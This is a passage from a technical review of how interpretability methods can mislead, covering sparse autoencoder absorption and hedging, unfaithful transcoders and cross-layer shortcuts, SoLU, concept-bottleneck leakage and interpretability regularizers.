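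Every language-model dictionary they tested showed absorption, including hundreds of public ones, and wider and sparser dictionaries had more of it. They counted a case only if the general feature did not activate at all and a single other feature clearly took over, so the true rate is probably higher. All the evidence comes from first letters, which are easy to label. It is less clear how common absorption is for concepts such as deception, where a feature's failure to activate would matter more.

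Purity and MonoScore wouldn't reveal absorption, because neither measures how many inputs a feature misses. Absorption changes a feature's definition from "starts with S" to "starts with S, unless the word is 'short'", and every further absorption adds another exception. This moves the dictionary's complexity into its definitions, which neither the sparsity penalty nor description length measures. Someone who thinks of interpretability as compression might still defend absorption, because "short" implies "starts with S" and naming both is redundant.

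### Feature hedging

Absorption occurs only when the dictionary has room for both properties. When it has too little room, a different problem appears, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) attributes to the reconstruction error rather than the sparsity penalty.

Suppose a dictionary has only one feature to cover both $f_1$ and $f_2$. They occur together on 10% of inputs, and $f_1$ occurs alone on another 30%. If the feature points exactly along $f_1$, the average squared error is 0.1, because the dictionary leaves out $f_2$ every time it occurs. If the encoder and decoder share one direction, the lowest possible error is about 0.07, reached when the feature points along roughly $f_1 + 0.3f_2$. So training produces a mixed feature, even though a feature for $f_1$ alone would be easier to understand. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help, because the mixed feature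 fires on exactly the same inputs as the pure one. If two properties rarely occur together, the feature includes a *negative* amount of the other one.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so the researchers looked for hedging indirectly. They trained a dictionary, added 64 new features and continued training. If an old feature had contained part of what a new one represents, it should now lose that part. The old features changed more along the new features' directions than along random ones, in dictionaries of every width from 128 to 65,536 features. The effect was much larger at widths of 4,096 and below. In one case, they added a single feature, which came to represent style sheets in web pages. The old feature that lost the most along this direction fired on the HTML attribute that links to style sheets.

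Hedging predicts these shifts, though they are less direct evidence than the ablations are for absorption. If both effects are as common as they seem, changing a dictionary's width can't fix both, because absorption gets worse in wider dictionaries and hedging in narrower ones.

### The wrong number of active features

Researchers usually compare dictionaries by plotting reconstruction error against L0, assuming that a lower error at the same L0 means a better dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, show that this comparison can lead researchers to reject a perfect dictionary.

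One experiment used data generated from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. A dictionary trained with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50. At an L0 of 5, a dictionary containing the true features could use only five at a time and had a mean squared error of 4.88. A dictionary trained at that L0 had an error of only 2.73, because it mixed true features that tend to occur together, so each of its active features could partly account for several of them at once.

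They also prove that when L0 is below its true value, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error. In a smaller example with a true L0 of 2, a dictionary that started out correct became mixed when they trained it at an L0 of 1.8. Starting too sparse can also cause lasting errors. When they raised L0 from 2 to the correct 11 during training, many features stayed wrong, whereas lowering it from 20 to 11 worked well.

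Setting L0 too high also mixes features, though many remain correct. Setting it too low damaged every feature in the experiment, especially those that fire most often. This may be one reason the features that carry most of the activation in sparse dictionaries are harder to describe.

For real models, they propose checking how much a dictionary's feature directions overlap on average. In the synthetic data, the overlap was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers built from a few dictionary features also worked best at an L0 of about 200. They conclude that most dictionaries in use are too sparse, since many public ones have an L0 below 100.

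The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than that from synthetic data. A feature can be useful to a classifier without being one of the model's true features, and the overlap curve can be nearly flat over a wide range. The absorption study found that first-letter features in Gemma-2-2B were cleanest at an L0 of 25 to 100. There may be no single correct L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that the same L0 can be too low for some features and too high for others.

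### Right outputs, wrong mechanism

A sparse autoencoder describes what a layer's activations contain, whereas a transcoder imitates the layer and so serves as an account of how the layer works. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, argues that this makes a transcoder's errors more serious, because it can have clear features and accurate outputs while using a different mechanism from the layer. He presents the work as preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in it.

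His example is a layer that takes the absolute value of each number in a list. Two ReLU units can do this exactly for one number:

$$|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

On random inputs, the transcoder learned almost exactly these units. Olah then made a single input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, appear repeatedly in the training data. With enough repetition, the transcoder learned a "datapoint feature" that recognizes $p$ and writes the whole answer:

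$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

For example, with $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, it fires at strength $3 - 2 = 1$ on $p$. The original layer treats $p$ like any other input, so it has nothing of this kind.

The formulas show why the loss can favour the datapoint feature. Let $c$ be the penalty for each active feature.

| On the repeated input $p$ | One unit per number | Datapoint feature |
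|---|---|---|
| Output | $(1, 1, 1, 0, \dots)$ | $(1, 1, 1, 0, \dots)$ |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Active features | 3 | 1 |
| Sparsity penalty | $3c$ | $c$ |

If $p$ makes up a fraction $r$ of the data, the datapoint feature saves an average of $2rc$ per input. But the ordinary features for the first three numbers now have to stay off on $p$, which can cause errors on other inputs. For example, $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - \frac{1}{2}x_2 - \frac{1}{2}x_3)$ is zero on $p$ and correct when $x_2$ and $x_3$ are zero, but wrong on some other inputs. Memorizing $p$ lowers the total loss only if $2rc$ is more than the loss these errors add. This fits Olah's finding that memorization depends on the product of the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty.

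The two mechanisms also respond differently to small changes in the input. If the first number in $p$ drops to 0.9, the true output is $(0.9, 1, 1, 0, \dots)$, but the datapoint feature alone would write 0.9 in all three places. The Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes with each input, captures this difference. For the first three numbers at $p$, it is

$$J_{\text{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{datapoint}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

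Olah added a penalty for the squared difference between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's, which would be 6 here. The datapoint feature disappeared, but some ordinary features remained slightly distorted.

Training can exploit this penalty too. A feature with large weights and a very negative bias can strongly affect the Jacobian while barely firing, so it adds almost nothing to the sparsity penalty. Penalties that come closer to counting active features reduce this problem. Olah also doesn't think a transcoder should match a real layer's Jacobian perfectly, because superposition adds interference that a good explanation should leave out.

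Nobody has shown that datapoint features like this one form in transcoders for real language models, but the Jacobians of those transcoders do differ from those of the layers they approximate. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measured this in six public transcoders for Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. In late layers, cosine similarity to the layer's Jacobian was 0.1 to 0.2 lower for the transcoders than for a sparse selection of the layer's own neurons. The comparison favours neurons, because a layer's Jacobian is built from its neurons' weights. But nearly all of the transcoders' agreement with the layer came from features that closely resemble single neurons, so there is little evidence that their other features match what the layer does.

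Transcoders may still be better than sparse autoencoders at finding a layer's true features. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested both on a model with known features. The directions the transcoder's features write had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, compared with 0.465 for the autoencoder. Having to reproduce what a layer does seems to rule out some wrong answers, but not all.

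### Skipping the steps in between

Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. This can simplify circuits when several layers build up the same feature, because one dictionary feature can replace many near-copies. In 2026, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* showed that letting features write to later layers can also remove real steps from an explanation.

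The researchers built a two-layer network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons, $\text{ReLU}(a-b-1)$, $\text{ReLU}(b-a-1)$, and the same pair for $c$ and $d$. One neuron in the first pair fires if $a$ and $b$ differ, and one in the second pair fires if $c$ and $d$ differ. The second layer has one neuron, which adds the four outputs and subtracts 1, so it fires only if $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$.

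A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its eight working features, all in the first layer, formed a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the four input combinations for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer. In the real network, the second layer depends on the first layer's results, and cutting the connection between the layers breaks the computation. A separate transcoder for each layer recovered the two steps.

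When the answer is true, three neurons are active in the original network, but the lookup table needs only one feature. On the other 12 inputs, the table used two or three features, while the original network has at most one active neuron. These counts aren't directly comparable, because the transcoder had to reproduce rescaled outputs in which an inactive neuron no longer has a value of zero. The example is therefore better evidence that the loss permits the shortcut than of how much the shortcut increases sparsity.

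The general reason to expect shortcuts is that writing to extra layers adds little to the sparsity penalty. If the penalty only counts active features, writing to extra layers adds nothing. Another common penalty multiplies a feature's strength by the length of its outputs to all layers, joined into one vector. Under this penalty, a feature of strength 1 that writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers adds $\sqrt{9} = 3$, while nine separate features that each write one such vector to a single layer would add 9.

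### Evidence from language models

If this happens in real models, cross-layer transcoders should use early features too much. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Separate transcoders for each layer, trained together under otherwise similar conditions, had roughly equal numbers across layers. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of a cross-layer circuit's contribution to the predicted token came from features in the first two layers, whereas with separate transcoders the contribution grew steadily with depth.

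The two kinds of transcoder can also support different explanations of the same behaviour. Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software licence. The cross-layer circuit makes this look like pure memorization, but the circuit from separate transcoders also includes features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features fired on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. Changing their strength made the model predict "selling" instead. The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer circuit.

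This is good evidence that the cross-layer circuit leaves something out. But different groups trained the two sets of transcoders for Gemma, so some differences may come from training choices. Nobody knows the true circuit, and the researchers accept that the model might use a shallow lookup, in which case the steps in between would be artifacts of the separate transcoders.

A larger experiment gives partial support. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder on the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base, with 360 active features per token to divide freely between layers. The third layer received 13.8 features, even though early layers are easy to reconstruct, while the last layer received only 0.9. This suggests that early features help reconstruct later layers. But the number peaked at 14.4 in the sixteenth layer, near the layers that are hardest to reconstruct,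 so the active features weren't all concentrated in the early layers.

Zhuo and colleagues also report more complete circuits. Their completeness scores measure how much of a circuit runs through features rather than through reconstruction error. A shortcut with perfect reconstruction could score very high, so a high score is not evidence that the circuit follows the model's real steps.

### Whether new inputs are the right test

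One commenter on the Boolean example argued that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it makes wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested trying values other than 1 and −1. For example, if $a = 1.25$, $b = -1.25$ and $c = d = 1$, the first layer produces 1.5 and the original network outputs 0.5. A lookup feature that fires only when $a - b + c - d$ exceeds 3 would stay off, because the sum is 2.5, so the two mechanisms disagree on this input even though they agree on all 16 training inputs.

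One of the researchers replied that faithfulness requires more than matching outputs. Two programs can multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication. They give the same output for every input, but a description of how one works would be false of the other.

An explanation that fails on new inputs is therefore unfaithful, but an unfaithful explanation can also succeed on them. Ablation can catch some of the unfaithful explanations that pass this test, because two mechanisms with the same outputs may fail differently when parts of them are removed. The commenter's test is still useful, since it doesn't require knowing the true mechanism and it checks for the kind of mistake that would mislead someone relying on the explanation.

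### Remedies and their costs

The best-studied remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka dictionary, whose nested subsets of features must each reconstruct the activations. If a small subset contains the S feature but not the "short" feature, that subset's error increases when the S feature fails to fire on "short". But each small subset acts as a narrow dictionary, which makes hedging worse.

In the hedging study, Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two errors by giving the smaller subsets less weight. In a synthetic example, a weight of 0.25 made the errors cancel almost exactly. In Gemma-2-2B, they made each subset's weight about 0.75 times that of the next larger one. The resulting dictionary did better than both an ordinary dictionary and an unweighted Matryoshka one on several tests, including targeted probe perturbation, and still did well on absorption. But another SAEBench test,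 which should measure the same thing as targeted probe perturbation, improved with more weight on the small subsets, and the researchers can't fully explain why. They also show that a single weight can't always correct every feature.

Other methods penalize features for being related. *MetaSAEs* (2026) penalizes a feature if a second dictionary can rebuild it from a few parts, and reports features that occur together less often and are easier to describe. OrtSAE, an earlier method it discusses, penalizes feature directions for being too similar. In the idealized example, this would discourage absorption, because $f_1 + f_2$ has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with $f_1$. But the real "short" feature had a similarity of only 0.12 with the first-letter direction, so a penalty aimed at high similarities might hardly affect it. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*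 (2025) instead builds general and specific features into separate levels, and reports better reconstruction than a standard autoencoder. This is encouraging, but mixing features can also improve reconstruction.

Another approach is to penalize interactions between features. An MLP neuron adds up the contributions of several features before applying its ReLU, so one feature's effect can depend on the others. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) penalizes every contribution to a neuron except the largest. The researchers trained a crosscoder, a dictionary whose features reconstruct several layers at once, on a small language model that writes children's stories.

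| Penalty strength | Largest feature's average share of a neuron's input | Increase in reconstruction loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | None |
| Mild | 60% | Almost none |
| 1,000 | 80% | About 20% |
| 2,000 | 92% | 25% |

A moderate penalty made individual features much more useful. At a strength of 200, keeping only the largest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the loss recovered by the full reconstruction, compared with 10% without the penalty. But a strength of 1,000 halved the loss recovered in the model's second layer, even when all the features were kept. Reconstruction loss rose by only about 20%, so anyone who tuned the penalty by watching reconstruction loss alone could easily make it too strong.

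The remedies for cross-layer transcoders are mostly proposals. One, suggested alongside the Boolean example, is to penalize a feature separately for each layer it writes to, so that writing to nine layers adds a penalty of 9 instead of 3. Someone who tried this on Qwen 3 models reported little change in how active features were distributed across layers, and found the penalty harder to tune. Another option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. This would prevent the longest shortcuts and speed up training, but a feature could still skip steps within its range, and one that really persists through many layers would need several copies.

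## What happens when the network itself is trained to look interpretable

Training the network itself to look interpretable, rather than training a dictionary or transcoder, may make the network harder to understand. Since at least 2017, researchers have tried to make networks clearer by changing their architecture, forcing a layer to output named concepts, or adding a penalty to the loss. They sometimes found that complexity had moved out of sight, and sometimes checked for this and didn't find it.

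### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to discourage polysemantic neurons by changing the activation function of a transformer's MLP layers, which turns each neuron's total input into its activation. Their function, SoLU, is

$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

The fraction is the softmax, which adds up to 1 across the layer, so neurons with large inputs suppress the others. In a layer of four neurons, inputs of (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). An input concentrated on one neuron, (4, 0, 0, 0), hardly changes, while one spread evenly, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. This weakens features stored across many neurons, which pushes training toward putting features on single neurons.

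SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. With layer normalization added after SoLU, models with up to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters) performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

To score a neuron, one of the researchers spent a minute or two reading roughly 20 passages that activated it strongly. The neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. They judged 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model each came from.

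| Model size | Ordinary model | SoLU with layer normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | About 35% interpretable | About 60% interpretable |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

The gap in the largest model is about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be chance. In a 16-layer model, layer normalization without SoLU produced about half the gain.

### How layer normalization lets features back in

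Layer normalization rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, so it can undo the shrinking that SoLU relies on. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, and one feature gives ten of them an input of 1 and the rest 0. SoLU shrinks the ten to 0.023. Layer normalization then subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which puts the ten 3.3 above the rest. If another neuron has an input of 8, SoLU outputs 7.7 for it, and after normalization the ten are only 0.001 above the inactive neurons. A feature spread over many neurons can therefore still reach later layers, but it is almost lost if another neuron is strongly active.

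Elhage and colleagues suspect that their models have two tiers of features like this. They inspected activations *before* normalization, where the spread-out feature in the example appears as only 0.023 and is easy to overlook.

They also point out that the softmax's denominator makes no difference to the finished model. It is the same for every neuron in the layer, so normalization cancels it:

$$\text{LN}(\text{SoLU}(x)) = \text{LN}(x\,e^{x})$$

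A network that used $x\,e^x$ instead would compute the same outputs, but its activations before normalization would look different. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from where the researchers read the activations rather than from what the network computes.

Their direct evidence for hidden features is suggestive. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". Weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words after normalization than before it. But the sorting was informal, and the researcher was not blinded. Performance also recovered when spread-out features could get through again, which fits the theory. But normalization might have helped simply by making training easier, which was why they first added it.

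The researchers who had judged SoLU later became more pessimistic about the interpretability measure they used. They found that a neuron's strongest activations are a worse guide to its other activations once researchers optimize the strongest ones to be clear, which is a Goodhart effect.

Some of the gain does seem real. One neuron in a one-layer model fires on base64, a way of encoding data as text. Its output weights raise the probability of random mixed-case strings, as expected if the neuron represents base64. The researchers could also interpret many neurons in the first MLP layer, where they had previously made almost no progress. They consider SoLU an improvement overall, even though it may hide some features.

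The more recent *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that MLP neurons in unmodified language models form as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do. Sparse neurons can still have several meanings, though.

### Why sparse activation isn't enough

Bricken and colleagues still found polysemantic neurons when only one neuron could fire at a time. The calculation behind their toy example with one neuron and four features also applies to larger layers.

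If $g$ equally common features all produce the same activations, the model's best prediction gives each feature's next token a probability of $1/g$. The cross-entropy loss, which language models train on, is then $\ln g$, while the squared error would be $1 - 1/g$. The table compares giving as many features as possible their own neuron with sharing the neurons evenly. In the larger example, exactly one of 100 neurons fires on each input.

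| Features and neurons | Grouping | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 features, 1 on/off neuron | One alone, three together | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| 4 features, 1 on/off neuron | Two and two | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 features, 100 neurons | 99 alone, 901 together | 6.13 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 features, 100 neurons | 100 groups of ten | 2.30 | 0.9 |

Cross-entropy favours sharing because it heavily penalizes lumping everything else into one large group, but squared error depends only on the number of groups. This is one reason the counterexample doesn't apply directly to sparse autoencoders, which train on squared error.

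The incentive also depends on how common the features are. If feature A makes up 70% of the inputs and the other three 10% each, giving A its own neuron leads to a loss of 0.33, while grouping A with B leads to 0.44. Very common features can therefore still get their own neurons. The counterexample shows only that sparse activation doesn't guarantee monosemantic neurons.

Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture can't make a language model fully monosemantic, and used dictionary learning instead. Gao and colleagues have since obtained much smaller circuits by training weight-sparse transformers, which limit connections instead of activations. But those models are also trained on cross-entropy, so some incentive to share neurons probably remains.

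### Concept bottlenecks

The designers of a concept bottleneck model assign meanings to neurons in advance, so nobody has to work them out later. One part of the network predicts a list of named concepts from the input, and a second part predicts the answer from those concepts alone. For example, the first part might detect "increased tremors" in movement data, and the second might use this to diagnose Parkinson's disease. A doctor could then check the concepts, correct a wrong one and see how the diagnosis changes.

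Researchers can train the two parts together by minimizing

$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{concepts}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}$$

or train the concept part first, without showing it any answers. The concept values are usually "soft", meaning that they are probabilities rather than a plain yes or no. This causes leakage, because a difference between 0.03 and 0.04 can tell the second part something that has nothing to do with the concept.

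Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated this with concepts that should have been useless. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and trained a network to output two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", so the correct value for both was always no. A second network then predicted from these two outputs whether the digit was odd or even. It was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

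The first network was trained without any information about odd and even, so training did not reward it for encoding this distinction. But its output depends on how far an image is from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", which varies with other properties of the image. The "is a 4" output correlated at −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied. That direction alone could tell odd from even 86% of the time.

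*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information about the answer $y$ that the soft concepts $\hat c$ add to the yes/no concepts $c$:

$$I(y;\hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c)$$

In the digit experiment, the true concepts leave one bit of uncertainty about whether a digit is odd or even. An accuracy of 69% means that at most 0.89 bits remain, so at least 0.11 bits leaked. This small amount of information raised accuracy by 19 percentage points.

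### Missing concepts

Leakage can be much larger when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the correct answer was yes if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the bottleneck had concepts for only the first two numbers.

Performance was measured by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random yes case above a random no case. If each of the two concept values carried information only about its own concept, together they would determine the answer when they agree and give no information about it when they disagree. They disagree in half the yes cases and half the no cases, so in a quarter of yes-no pairs the model would have to guess which case to rank higher. The best possible AUC would therefore be $1 - \frac{1}{4}\times\frac{1}{2} = 0.875$. The trained model got 0.999 because it had passed information about the third number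 through the two concept values, each of which predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75.

The obvious remedies didn't work well. A spare unit added for the missing concept didn't reliably learn it, and sometimes learned about the other two concepts instead. Another method removes correlations between the concepts, but uncorrelated values can still contain information about each other.

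Yes/no concepts help more. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested datasets whose concepts reveal nothing about the answer, and switching from soft to yes/no concepts lowered accuracy from a high level to near 50%. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of random yes/no concepts can capture a surprising amount about simple images. A longer list of concepts gives the network more room to leak information, even if every concept is yes/no.

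Later measurements suggest that leakage is common in newer designs too. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) measured two kinds of leakage. In one, a concept's value reveals too much about the answer, and in the other, it reveals too much about the other concepts. Their scores predicted better than earlier measures how models perform when people correct the concept values. They traced leakage to incomplete lists of concepts, weak training on the concepts, an unsuitable second part of the model, and concept values that can hold too much information. Concept embedding models, which replace each concept's single number with a vector, had both kinds of leakage.

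In practice, correcting a concept may have the wrong effect. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the model's concepts, so training may encode information about spread in the value for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly also change the information about spread that the model uses.

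It is harder to establish how large a leak is than to show that it exists. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues tested another information measure, mainly on synthetic data, in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025). They found that the measure's stability depends on the classifier used to estimate it.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defends leakage when the list of concepts is incomplete, because preventing it can then greatly reduce accuracy. Leakage can also help identify problems with the list. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest looking for missing or badly chosen concepts if soft concepts predict the answer much better than yes/no ones. But higher accuracy doesn't make the concepts' labels any truer, and a person who trusts those labels will still misunderstand the model.

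### Training for and against class selectivity

Instead of naming concepts in advance, researchers can reward each unit for responding to only one class. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, trained image classifiers both for and against this property. If $\mu_{\max}$ is a unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average on all the other classes, its selectivity is

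$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

A unit's selectivity is 0 if it responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. The training loss was the usual loss minus $\alpha$ times the average selectivity, so a positive $\alpha$ rewards selectivity and a negative one penalizes it. The table shows results for one network, ResNet18, on Tiny ImageNet, which contains small photographs from 200 classes.

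| $\alpha$ | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.12 | About the same as at 0 |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| 0 | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| 5 | Above 0.35 | About 25% |

Even the smallest reward for selectivity reduced accuracy. In a second network, cutting selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 had no effect on accuracy, and cutting it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only two points.

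These results are a good argument against class selectivity as a training goal, but a much weaker one against monosemanticity. Suppose a unit fires equally on 100 of the 200 classes because they are all animals. It has one clear meaning and is useful for classification, but its selectivity is only 0.34. Training that pushes every unit's selectivity towards 1 would get rid of this unit.

Training on a score that doesn't depend on classes seems to harm accuracy less. When Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues fine-tuned an image classifier with MonoLoss in 2026, its accuracy hardly changed. But they applied the score to one added layer, while Leavitt and Morcos applied theirs throughout the network, so the two results aren't closely comparable.

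### Did the selectivity go somewhere else?

A network trained to reduce the selectivity of its units could still be selective in a way that the score doesn't measure. Suppose one unit fires at 1.0 on cats and 0.9 on dogs, and another does the reverse. With only these two classes, each unit has a selectivity of about 0.05. But subtracting one unit's activation from the other's separates cats from dogs perfectly, so later layers can still distinguish them.

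Leavitt and Morcos tested in two ways whether training had only rotated the selectivity away from individual units. First, they compared networks using a method that ignores rotations and similar linear changes. If the selectivity had only been rotated, networks trained against it should have looked as similar to ordinary networks as they did to each other, but they looked less similar to ordinary networks. Second, they searched for the combinations of units with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty increased, so training seems to have removed selectivity instead of moving it into combinations of units.

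Both checks cover only linear changes, and in the last two convolutional layers the maximum stayed about the same. The researchers think this is because those layers are close to the output, which has to separate the classes. Some selectivity may therefore have moved into combinations of units there.

They also checked for shortcuts to a high score in the networks trained *for* selectivity. A unit can look selective by being inactive on nearly all inputs, but most units were active on at least 80% of inputs even when accuracy had clearly fallen.

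### Penalizing the wrong reasons

Explanation regularizers score explanations rather than units. During training, they compute an explanation of the network's predictions and penalize the network if the explanation is bad. This may make the network simpler, or it may improve the explanations only on the inputs that the penalty covers.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used input gradients, which measure how much a small change to each part of the input would affect the prediction. People mark the parts that should be irrelevant, and the loss is

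$$\text{cross-entropy} + \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 + \lambda_2\|\theta\|^2$$

where $A_{nd}$ is 1 if someone marked part $d$ of example $n$ as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, and $\theta$ contains the network's weights.

One test used images of handwritten digits with a grey patch in a corner. The shade of the patch revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network was right on 99.6% of the training images but only 55% of the test images. With a penalty for relying on the patches during training, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same level as for digits without patches.

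A low penalty alone wouldn't prove that the network ignores the patch. The training patches have only ten shades, one per digit. A network could read the digit from the patch and still have a gradient of zero on every training image if its output stayed flat around each shade and jumped between them. Input gradients, which Ross and colleagues call "first-order explanations", miss this kind of dependence. But such a network would have failed on the randomized test patches, so the recovered accuracy is good evidence that the network stopped relying on the patch.

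This shows only that the network used the digit instead of the patch, not that it became simpler. Fel and colleagues' 2026 penalty on bird classifiers also passed a test of behaviour. It works in almost the same way but uses a direction inside the network instead of marked pixels. Both methods require someone to know in advance what the network shouldn't use.

### Networks that a small tree can imitate

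Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, trained networks to be easy for a person to simulate. They fitted a decision tree to a network's yes/no predictions and penalized the average number of questions the tree has to ask:

$$\Omega(W) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \text{PathLength}(\text{tree}, x_n)$$

Fitting a tree isn't differentiable, so the researchers trained a small second network to estimate the tree's path length from the first network's weights, and used the gradient of that estimate. Training could have lowered the estimate without lowering the true path length, but they report that the two tracked each other during training.

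On a synthetic task, the method reached an AUC of about 0.9 with an average path of ten questions, while networks with ordinary weight penalties needed more than 25. In a two-dimensional example, the boundary between the network's yes and no predictions changed from a curve into straight steps, like those of a decision tree. Both the network's behaviour and its explanation became simpler in that example.

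The trees for speech and medical tasks agreed with their networks on 81–93% of test examples. Wu and colleagues consider this trustworthy in most cases, but it should be compared with the agreement a trivial tree would get. If a network predicts survival for 85% of patients, a tree that always predicts survival will agree with it 85% of the time. The trees also don't explain the networks' predictions on the remaining 7–19% of examples.

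The penalty doesn't capture all of a network's complexity. A follow-up, *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019), also averages the path length over training examples, so complicated behaviour on other kinds of input doesn't increase the penalty. The tree imitates only the network's outputs, so the calculation behind them can be as complicated as before. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) applied a similar idea to a network's internal connections, with more success at predicting failures.

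### Networks that are locally linear

Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, made networks easier to explain one input at a time. For each training input, their method samples $m$ nearby points $x'_j$, fits a linear model with coefficients $\beta$ to the network's predictions $f(x'_j)$, and penalizes the error of the fit:

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(f(x'_j) - \beta^\top x'_j\big)^2$$

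This is close to what LIME does when it explains a prediction. On test data from seven regression problems, the penalty improved the quality of explanations by at least about 25%, and often by more than 50%, with similar or slightly better accuracy. The gain therefore wasn't confined to the training points.

They also tried MAPLE, another explanation method, which chooses its own neighbourhoods. An earlier version of the work, *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability (HILL 2019 Version)* (2019), treats this as a test of whether the benefit carries over, because the penalty doesn't use MAPLE's neighbourhoods. MAPLE's explanations improved too. In a user study, people found it easier to change a model's prediction when they had explanations of the regularized model.

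This is good evidence that the networks became smoother around each point, but a smooth model can still be complicated. For example, a model's predicted house price might rise and fall repeatedly as floor area increases. The model would be almost linear over nearly every small range of floor areas, but describing the whole model would require listing every turn.

A faster version of the penalty varies only one input feature at a time, so it can miss interactions between features. For example, $f(x) = x_1x_2$ gets no penalty because it is linear in each feature when the other is fixed. Yet the effect of $x_1$ depends entirely on $x_2$, and no single linear explanation describes this. The faster version also improved explanations, but by less on average.

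What counts as simple also depends on the explanation method. Plumb and colleagues note that LIME has trouble explaining small decision trees, because a tree's predictions change abruptly. A network that Wu and colleagues' penalty favours could therefore do badly on Plumb and colleagues' penalty.

Recent attempts to train language models to explain themselves have a similar limitation. In *Would this change your answer?*, the trained explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones.

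### Which networks hid complexity

The evidence for hidden complexity differs a lot between these methods.

| Method | Hidden complexity | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottlenecks | Shown | The second part gives answers that the named concepts can't support |
| SoLU with layer normalization | Suspected | Weak activations often don't fit a neuron's apparent meaning |
| Tree regularization | Suspected | The trees miss 7–19% of predictions, and nobody checked the internal calculation |
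| Local linear fits | Looked for, not found | Explanations also improved on new points and with a second method |
| Training against selectivity | Looked for, mostly not found | Combinations of units also became less selective |
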